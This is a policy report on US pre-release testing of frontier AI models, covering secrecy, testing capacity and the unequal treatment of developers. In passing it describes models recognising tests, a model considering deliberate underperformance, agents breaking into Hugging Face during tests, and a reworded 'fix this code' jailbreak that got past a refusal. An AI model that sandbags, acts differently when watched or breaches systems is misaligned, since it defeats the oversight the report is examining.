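A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make it look safer than it is. It may also behave worse because it treats the situation as fictional, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI cannot yet tell to what extent the agents in its July incident believed the scenario was fictional.

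With white-box access, researchers can look for internal patterns that accompany a model's recognition of a test, suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Outside testers with black-box access cannot do this, so they have to make their tests more realistic or rely on the developer's analysis. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo, an outside evaluator, had already raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

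Tests are hard to make more realistic because the most realistic environment is the live internet, where UK AISI's agents got into trouble. Simulations are safer but less conclusive. In one Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, against roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5, according to Ticong. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict the model's real-world behavior. The drop between the two models is encouraging, but neither percentage is an estimate of risk to the public.

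Tests of dangerous abilities are less exposed to this problem, because success is harder for a model to fake than good behaviour. A model could still fail on purpose, however. Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5 with its safety training removed sometimes considered underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

### Staff, money and computing power

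Good tests are expensive, and few current figures show what the agencies can spend. Third Way put CAISI's budget at $15 million. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, an unofficial reference page, lists six technical teams as of April 2026 and 17 assignments from the administration's AI Action Plan, so testing unreleased models is only part of the centre's work.

For METR's investigation, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which the company provided free. They studied roughly 1,300 records of agents' work. The records were so numerous and long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. At $400,000 each, the computing for fewer than 40 such investigations would use up CAISI's whole budget, leaving nothing for salaries. An ordinary evaluation presumably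 costs much less, but the budget still leaves little room for unexpected costs.

Developers can also reassign staff much faster than a government agency can. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by transferring staff from other teams. An agency with a fixed budget and security clearance requirements would struggle to do that when several companies release models in the same month.

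Anthropic's promise of staff and computing power would help, as would similar offers from other companies. But a tester who runs out of credits halfway through has to ask the company it is testing for more. METR faces a related pressure because it depends on good relations with developers. It wrote that its wish not to discourage future cooperation had affected some judgement calls in drafting its report, although it stood by its conclusions.

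The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding testing capacity without relying on developers. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models, while cleared agencies kept the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and relevant staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. Another layer of review would take time, which is a serious drawback when only 30 days are available, but using the centres would still be quicker than building the same expertise inside CAISI.

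### Findings that would show testing works

The most direct evidence that testing before release works would be a dated record showing that testers found a serious problem before launch, the developer fixed it, and the same testers could no longer reproduce it. The testing would have succeeded if outsiders then attacked the released model for several months and found nothing worse. Fable 5 meets part of this standard because CAISI tested the repair, but the repair came after launch.

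Agencies could also estimate how many weaknesses their tests miss. Suppose two teams test the same model separately and each finds 10 serious weaknesses. If eight of these are the same, a standard estimate puts the total at 10 × 10 ÷ 8, or about 12, and the teams have found nearly all of them. If only two are the same, the estimate rises to 50, of which the teams have found 18. Teams trained in the same methods tend to find the same weaknesses, so the true total could be higher than the estimate.

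For a tougher check, a developer could plant a hidden weakness or ability in a model and see whether government testers find it with their usual access and time. If testers regularly missed what was planted, officials would have to treat a clean report on a real model with great caution. If they found it only when they could examine the model's internals, that would be a strong argument for routinely giving them that access.

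Outsiders also need some results they can repeat. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because these depend on private methods, large budgets or settings that customers cannot use. It added that this is common across the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about some aspects of its testing.

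To find out whether testing catches the dangers of internal deployment, testers would need to examine a model before employees used it widely, predict what it might do with the company's tools, and compare those predictions with the incidents that followed. If a model passed and then broke into another company's systems, the testing would clearly have failed, even if the model never went on sale.

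## Who may see the rules, the models and the results

Outsiders cannot repeat most of the government's tests, so they have to judge the arrangement by what officials and developers disclose, which so far is very little. The administration has withheld the August framework, the NSA's benchmark and threshold, most test results and the lists of trusted partners. The case for secrecy is much stronger for some of these than for others.

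| Private matter | Who can see it | What secrecy can protect | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The August framework | Officials and the companies they briefed | Perhaps a few sensitive passages | Other developers cannot tell what they would be joining |
| Benchmark and threshold | Officials with security clearances, and possibly cleared staff at developers | Attack methods, and tests that developers could train for | Developers cannot predict whether a model is covered |
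| Test results | The testing agencies and usually the developer | Unrepaired weaknesses and trade secrets | The public hears the government's findings mainly from the company |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the officials who review its list | The partners' own security | Organisations left out cannot learn why |

### The unpublished framework

The June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and Axios noted that it does not require officials to publish the framework. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the government does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. At the briefing on 4 August, officials told the invited companies that the text would stay private. They also promised a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The White House did not respond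 when Semafor asked for its reasons.

According to a Politico report that Gioino relays, the three companies best placed to game the framework sent in edits to a draft. Officials can therefore hardly be hiding it to prevent gaming, which is why regulators sometimes keep rules secret. If some passages describe attack methods or a developer's secrets, officials could remove them and publish the rest. They may be keeping the framework secret to leave themselves room to change their minds, since an agency that misses a published deadline faces complaints.

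Private rules are a bigger problem for a voluntary scheme than for most others. Semafor found that some people in the industry worried that companies not included in the briefing would not submit their models, because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

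Civil society groups usually allied with one party or the other also objected. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, signed a letter asking for the framework's release. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) concedes that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions, but insists that they disclose the standards, requirements and structure. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, complained that the public has "no visibility" into who shaped the framework and cannot judge whether its benchmarks are any good.

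On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the participating companies. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the four had produced a record by 1 September, when the group sued. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the text is final, apparently unclassified and already held by private parties.

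The two sides reached an agreement that month. ONCD later declined in a letter to give the group key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and internal deliberations as well as classified records, so an unclassified document can lawfully stay private. But officials would struggle to call a finished text an internal deliberation after showing it to outside companies. No version of the framework appears to have become public by early December.

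### The benchmark and the threshold

Secrecy makes the most sense for the tests themselves. A high score on the NSA's benchmark brings government review, so a developer that had seen the tasks might train its model to fail those particular ones while keeping the underlying ability. On an ordinary benchmark, a developer can cheat by training the model on the questions to raise its score. Attackers could also learn from the tasks which kinds of system the agencies think are vulnerable.

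These reasons apply less well to the threshold. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that a developer has to enter the process to find out whether its model is covered. De Mooy, a policy consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that a developer should be able to predict whether its model will be covered before it finishes training. She accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, and cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which its export rules apply, while keeping its own assessment methods secret.

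A published threshold for hacking might be that the model breaks into a defended company network, without human help, in more than half of its attempts. The NSA would keep its test network secret, but a developer could build a similar one and estimate the result. Some developers would then try to score just below the threshold. That is a problem only if they hide the model's ability, because officials want models that are actually worse at breaking into networks.

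Computing power would be easier to publish and measure. An earlier federal rule and the Great American AI Act both used a training threshold of 10^26 operations. De Mooy considers such a figure useful for deciding which models to look at, but a poor definition of danger, because further training can make a model much more capable with little extra computing.

### Test results

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June, administration officials told it to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the heads of ONCD and the White House science office about the reported pause and asked them to let the centre publish (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that its research helps the companies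 that build models and benchmarks.

The government has become less open about CAISI in other ways. *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, by Rozen, Acharya and Shakil, notes that details of the centre's May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House also negotiates over releases. Closer ties to it need not change any test result, but without published reports outsiders cannot check whether the negotiators' decisions agree with the testers' findings.

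Some of this material is dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak helps attackers until the developer blocks it, and a report on a model's internals could reveal trade secrets. But testers can describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it, as UK AISI did in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. Attackers can still learn from such a description that a weakness exists, so there is a case for waiting to publish until the developer has fixed it, though a much weaker one for never publishing.

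The Cato Institute argues that secret results defeat the purpose of testing, which is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. People can suspect the government of cronyism or of ignoring a serious flaw when it approves a model, and of political motives when it restricts one. Cato also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage after the government approved the model. The June order does not settle that question. A court would find it hard to decide how much weight to give the approval without knowing what the testers had examined.

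### The lists of trusted partners

Anthropic was choosing its partners itself when it announced Mythos Preview in April, and it named 11. Once the government began helping to choose them, no more names were made public. In September Protect Democracy wrote that neither the identity of any trusted partner nor the criteria for becoming one was public. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have access.

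Keeping the partners' names private makes sense for security, because a thief who wanted to use a powerful hacking model could look for the partner with the weakest defences. That does not justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners. A regional hospital group or a university laboratory that wants early access does not know whether to apply, to whom, or what it would have to show. De Mooy calls the lists "industrial policy without accountability" and expects researchers, small firms and civil society groups to lose out, because they have no standing to negotiate.

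### Access for Britain and other allies

On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not kept UK AISI from testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5's safeguards before their release in June, though US agencies may have seen both models first.

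Anthropic seems to have complied. It released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and wrote that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the decision to the White House. That seems more likely than the other possible reason, a July incident in which agents got out of control during UK AISI's own tests. OpenAI declined to comment, and it is unclear whether it withheld anything.

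The official's reason has some merit, because if a new model can find flaws in software that American hospitals use, a short head start gives those hospitals time to install fixes. But UK AISI is a testing body and can examine a model that stays on the developer's servers. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told The Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping British testers out does little to prevent theft.

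Making UK AISI wait also makes its work less useful. It was already short of time with Fable 5. If it had to start after the Americans finished, the developer would have less time, or none, to fix the problems UK AISI found. US officials would also lose an independent check on their own testers.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give the institute early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, citing the Telegraph, writes that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately and that the restored access also covers models from Google DeepMind.

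British access therefore stopped and restarted within weeks, and no published rule governed either decision. The British government seems to have concluded that it needs more than goodwill. The day after the reported reversal, Narayan was due to give a speech arguing that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common safety standards.

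It is also not public whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the August framework. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. The EU depends less on being invited, because its AI Office has a legal right to evaluate models that companies offer in Europe. That right probably does not cover a model like Mythos 5.1 while its developer supplies it only to American organisations, and it does not guarantee that the office can evaluate a model before release.

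Other allies have even less information. Reddy, who writes from India, thinks the events of June left it very uncertain who will get access to frontier models and strengthened the case for countries to build their own. Customers there may also turn to Chinese models, as Senate Democrats have warned. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that those models attract customers mainly through their price and the ability to customise them, though he agreed that unpredictable American policy makes the problem worse.

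### Why secrecy weakens the decisions themselves

People can accept a decision that goes against them if they can see that officials followed known rules and had evidence. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June could see neither the rules nor the evidence, and Anthropic, by its own account, knew little more. When officials give no reasons, outsiders cannot tell a careful decision from a careless one, which is bad for officials who have been careful.

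Congress has a further claim to information, because the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from a statute. Five Democratic senators made this argument in an August letter, reprinted in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. They sent nine requests and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Among other things, they asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, what a company can do to rebut a finding, and whether outside experts can take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how the government records the model changes it tells developers to make, including informal demands backed by the prospect of an export control.

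Congress needs such records to compare cases. To judge whether the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were proportionate, a committee would need results from the same tests on both models, the dates officials learned those results, and the changes each company made. Only some of the dates are public.

Secrecy can also leave Congress without the facts it needs to legislate. A senior official said that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally challenged" without the legal protections in a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. That law was due to expire on 30 September. Protect Democracy pointed out that members were debating the law's renewal while the government had not disclosed which companies belonged to Gold Eagle or on what terms.

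The letters have continued. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators asked administration officials in October how far the industry had influenced the framework. From January, Democratic committee chairs will also be able to issue subpoenas.

### Ways to disclose more

De Mooy starts from the view that governments can reasonably review powerful models before release. Her five questions effectively outline a procedure that officials could publish without revealing any test.

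| De Mooy's question | Public answer so far | What she proposes |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A classified cyber threshold | Unclassified categories of ability, the standard of evidence and the steps to a decision |
| How long can review last? | Up to 30 days, with nothing on extensions | A fixed maximum, after which the developer can release the model |
| Who gets early access? | Partners whom the developer and the government select | Published criteria |
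| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order provides no appeal | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction, and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | The order sets no duty to report | Yearly statistics, unclassified summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions |

She would also limit officials to five decisions. They could clear the model, clear it with conditions, limit its deployment, delay it for a set time to gather evidence, or restrict it under a law they name. They would have to give written reasons for each decision. Officials could still have asked OpenAI for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, but they would have had to record it as a limited deployment and explain why.

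Release by default is the riskiest of De Mooy's proposals, because an understaffed agency could run out of time to assess a dangerous model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a similar deadline in OpenAI's proposals for mandatory testing would make the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. De Mooy's answer is to require officials who want more time to invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. That is reasonable if such a power exists, but the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June showed how doubtful the available powers are.

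Agencies could publish redacted summaries of test results once the developer has fixed the problems found. A useful summary would state the version tested, how much access and time the testers had, how serious the worst finding was and whether the fixes worked. It could leave out the prompts, the attack code and anything about how the developer trained the model.

Some details will be too sensitive even for that. Confidential reports to Congress could cover them, as they already do for foreign investment reviews. If the reports recorded the same facts about every model, members could compare cases, though they could not tell the public what they had found. A public version would need some care because few companies make frontier models. If the NSA designated three models in a year, competitors could probably guess which ones. That would do little harm when the launches are public.

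Outside auditors could check the work of developers and agencies by reading the full results under a confidentiality agreement and publishing only a verdict. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that this is the quickest route, because OpenAI's plan relies on a network of private assessors that someone would have to build from scratch. It suggests that government assessment might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Private auditors would at least be independent of the White House, which matters more if CAISI's staff now report there.

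Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* makes this point with a comparison to banking, where outside auditors have to understand how regulators define a violation. An auditor who has not read the August framework cannot tell whether anyone is following it. Publishing the framework would therefore make the other options more useful. It is also the easiest option, since the text is finished and the largest companies have already seen it.

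A duty to report needs a consequence for ignoring it. De Mooy suggests that a missed report should trigger a notice to Congress or to an agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog), and that the review scheme should expire after repeated failures unless Congress renews it. Trump could order the agencies to do most of this now, but he or a later president could cancel the order just as easily, so a lasting duty would have to come from Congress.

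## Whether developers are treated alike

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials favour some developers over others. Consistent treatment means that models posing similar risks face similar conditions, whoever made them. Conditions can still vary with risk. A model that can break into a bank's network unaided should face stricter conditions than one that can only explain how such attacks work, and strong safeguards can justify lighter conditions for a capable model.

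An outsider comparing two cases needs to know what each model can do, how hard its safeguards are to bypass, who can use it and what officials demanded. Companies publish some of this in their system cards, but outsiders learn about the government's demands mainly from leaks and company announcements. Officials had no framework in June but had one by September, so a difference in treatment between those months may reflect a change of policy rather than favouritism.

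### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The fairest comparison is between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, because officials dealt with both in June. OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 on par with Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards. The public went without Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its preview began.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced similar delays, but the consequences differed. Most of OpenAI's customers had never used GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable while people were relying on it. Developers found automated work stopped halfway through, Axios reported, and companies rushed to switch to other models. Anthropic was also under a legal order and accepted continuing commitments. Nobody has reported similar commitments by OpenAI.

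Some of the difference in treatment has a fair explanation. Amazon had reported a jailbreak in Fable 5, and nobody had reported one in GPT-5.6. Officials also reached OpenAI before its launch, when a delay does less damage. OpenAI agreed to what officials wanted and Anthropic refused, but a company's willingness to agree doesn't show how risky its model is. The request to OpenAI may also have been firmer than it sounded. According to sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval from government agencies.

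The continuing commitments are harder to justify. Officials have the same reasons to want early access and prompt notice of jailbreaks from OpenAI as from Anthropic. OpenAI may have made similar promises in private. If it did not, only Anthropic risks a new export control for breaking its commitments.

In July, OpenAI's agents, some of them running GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face. The Commerce Department is not known to have threatened OpenAI with the kind of order it had sent Anthropic, even though Amazon's jailbreak, unlike the break-in, had harmed nobody. One defence is that withdrawing the public product would not have dealt with the cause, because Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity and the agents were running with reduced safeguards inside OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also acted without a known order. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some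 of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. But officials had taken Fable 5 off the market over what someone might do with it, so they owed the public an explanation of why actual harm called for a weaker response.

### Later releases

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after officials finished the framework. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that Astra was the company's first model to cross the "critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's own risk framework. GPT-5.6 had fallen short of that level.

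OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra attacked a widely used browser, supervised by experts who gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never broke into a fully hardened target.

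Despite these abilities, Astra's restricted period was apparently shorter than GPT-5.6's. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offered the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days".

Better safeguards could justify this. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first. Before the launch, OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model, but it is unclear what those agencies found or whether they set any terms.

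Google began more cautiously. On 30 September it gave only trusted cybersecurity defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon and said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Paying subscribers were to get access next. Argon probably reached more users in mid-October, since *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) says it was introduced two weeks before its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Argon was restricted for about as long as GPT-5.6.

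Carbon went first to members of Google's Fairwind Program, which gives organisations such as internet providers early access so they can fix flaws in their systems. A directory listing, TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), adds that Google was again taking part in the government's process and gave no date for general release.

| Model | First release | First users | Reported government role | Wider release |
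|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | General public | Testing before launch, then export controls | Restored 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Selected partners | Export controls, then approval for some US users | None; selected users only |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 approved partners | Request for a limited preview; CAISI testing | 9 July |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | American organisations | Talks about extending access | None at launch |
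| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | A limited set of organisations | OpenAI promised to work with agencies on testing | Paying users, planned within days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Trusted cyber defenders | Voluntary process before release | Probably mid-October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | Fairwind members | Voluntary process before release | No date given at launch |

The table leaves out Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and the latest models from Meta and xAI. It therefore compares only three developers and cannot show whether companies further from the frontier got easier terms.

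By the autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all giving selected organisations first access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. That is more consistent than what happened in June, but officials may not have caused the change. Anthropic had chosen to release Mythos Preview this way in April, and the others may have copied it.

Comparing the nationalities of each company's early users would be a good way to check whether officials treated developers alike. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. If Google or OpenAI could supply foreign organisations with equally capable models at the time, officials were not applying one rule. The companies' lists of early users would show whether this happened, but they are private.

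### Other models and Amazon's report

Amazon's jailbreak was very simple. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises the account of Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak.

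In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave eight models that task, including Haiku 4.5, from its smallest and cheapest line, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

If finding those flaws was enough to take a model off the market, officials applying the standard equally would also have removed GPT-5.5 and several older Claude models, though nobody could have recalled Kimi K2.7. If it was not enough, they needed another reason to act against Fable 5.

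They may have had one. Someone who fully bypasses Fable 5's safeguards has the abilities of Mythos 5, a stronger model than GPT-5.5. A minor jailbreak of Fable 5 is therefore more worrying, because an attacker might be able to extend it. UK AISI had already extended a different jailbreak of Fable 5 from single questions to longer tasks in about two days. Anthropic's comparison covers what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, not what they might have got with more work.

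Anthropic was also testing a claim made against its own product, and it did not publish how often each model succeeded or how much prompting each one needed. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. The researchers had supplied code that they knew was flawed, and finding a flaw in such code is easier than finding one in a large program that may have none.

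Moussouris thought the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique almost entirely, but the fix did make the model worse, as she predicted, because the new classifier interrupts more ordinary coding. As far as is known, OpenAI has not had to block the same request in GPT-5.5. Fable 5's customers may therefore be interrupted more often to prevent something that another company's customers can do freely.

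If officials judge a model by what it adds to existing tools, the first developer to reach a new level of ability faces the strictest terms, because its model adds the most. A competitor that reaches the same level six months later can argue that its model adds nothing new and should be released without conditions. The leading developer could therefore feel singled out even if officials apply the rule faithfully to everyone.

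### The security experts' letter

Moussouris also signed the June 2026 open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the startup Corridor and formerly of Facebook, organised the letter. By 15 June about 100 security professionals had signed, including people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom.

The letter's signatories argued that models of the Mythos class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said that AI had been doing both at superhuman levels since the previous year, and that experts were already auditing code with other models, some of them open source. They thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason while adversaries were advancing quickly.

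The letter's signatories know the work well, though many of them also had a professional interest in getting a useful tool back. Anthropic's later tests suggest they were right about Amazon's finding, but their broader claim about Mythos is doubtful. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", and Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's test ranges for hacking. An official could accept the letter's account of the jailbreak and still think the model needed special care.

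### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave people reason to suspect that the June order was a punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, after it refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude.

Courts have disagreed over whether that label was unlawful retaliation, and Anthropic has asked for the ruling it lost to be reconsidered. Neither ruling was about the export controls.

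There is some evidence that hostility affected the June decision. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking said that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that neither Anthropic's choice of her nor Chris Krebs's endorsement of her analysis had helped. Trump fired Krebs as head of CISA after Krebs contradicted his claims of election fraud. If this single anonymous account is accurate, officials were influenced by a reviewer's politics, which have no bearing on whether a jailbreak is dangerous.

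In late June, Axios reported that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree before the restrictions could end. The Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic, could therefore delay the sale of Anthropic's product to everyone else. It had a conflict of interest even if it used this influence fairly.

In April, while the White House was objecting to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, OpenAI was starting to brief members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to get them vetted and signed up for its security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The White House may have favoured OpenAI, or officials may have considered its model less dangerous or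 governments safer customers than companies.

The main evidence against retaliation is that officials restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after Fable 5, citing similar abilities, although they had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had warned about Fable 5. The NSA was testing Mythos in April despite the Pentagon's label, so at least part of the government was willing to work with Anthropic. Officials also gave security reasons for the order, including that foreign military intelligence might use the models.

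The administration later praised Anthropic. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that their joint efforts had "yielded significant progress", and an administration source told Axios that the company had "worked positively with the government". This praise is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had by then changed its safeguards and promised further cooperation, and a government that had set out to discipline a company would also praise it for complying.

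Retaliation is probably not the main reason for the controls, but hostility may well have affected how abruptly and broadly officials imposed them.

The Pentagon's choice of suppliers is a separate matter. Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand* reports that in the spring the Pentagon expanded its agreements for classified networks with eight vendors, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. A customer can reasonably prefer sellers who accept its terms, but it becomes a problem if a dispute over what the military buys affects what other customers are allowed to use.

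### Open-weight, smaller and Chinese developers

The August framework reportedly covers only closed models. On risk alone, the case for covering open-weight models is stronger. Once an open-weight model is released, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw it, so testing could prevent harm only before release.

The exemption makes more sense if open models trail closed ones by long enough for defenders to fix the flaws that closed models find. There may be such a lag on the hardest tasks, but there was none for the flaws in Amazon's report, which Kimi K2.7 could find as well as Fable 5.

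Nolan describes two opposing effects the exemption could have on competition. It may help companies that are trying to catch up, because they can release a model when it is ready, without giving officials up to 30 days of access or agreeing with them on its first users. But it may also hurt these companies if customers come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

Both could be true for different customers. A start-up that wants a cheap model it can modify is unlikely to care about a federal review, while a bank's lawyers might ask for one. The government does not publish its conclusions, but a developer can advertise that it took part, as Google did with Gemini 4. Officials could remove most of the disadvantage for makers of open models by letting them volunteer for review, which the June order already seems to permit.

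Only a handful of companies were in the room when officials explained the framework, a source told Nolan, and some of the smaller developers left out fear that the government is helping to entrench the largest firms.

Axios reported that officials would probably leave less advanced models out of the review. This is reasonable because those models pose less risk, but it doesn't justify keeping the rules from their developers. A small company whose next model turns out to be very good at hacking would have to plan its launch around terms that its largest competitors have known since August.

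Chinese developers are outside the arrangement because the framework excludes open-weight models, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release, and because the American government has little goodwill to offer them in return for early access. It cannot get them to accept the same conditions as American companies just by asking. Conditions on American models can also push customers towards Chinese ones, as happened in June when some companies replaced Fable 5 with Chinese models.

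CAISI can still give Chinese open-weight models the same tests it gives American models, because it does not need a developer's permission to download open weights and test them. Defenders would learn from the results what attackers already have, and officials could better judge how much delaying an American model improves safety.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks would make some of these comparisons easier. Two of its four criteria, capability gain and breadth, describe what an attacker gets. The other two, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, describe how soon a jailbreak could become a problem in practice. The outline does not include a formula for combining the four criteria.

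Two invented cases illustrate the scoring, assuming each score runs from 1 to 5. In the minor case, someone copies a phrase from a public forum, and on the first try it gets a model to explain a common programming error that free models also explain. In the severe case, a skilled team spends two months developing a method that makes a model find new flaws and write working attacks on power grids, banks and phones. No existing tool can do nearly as much, and nobody outside the team knows the method.

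| Criterion | What a high score means | Minor case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than with existing tools | 1 | 5 |
| Breadth | The method works for many kinds of attack | 1 | 5 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort | 5 | 1 |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily find it | 5 | 1 |
| Simple total | | 12 | 12 |

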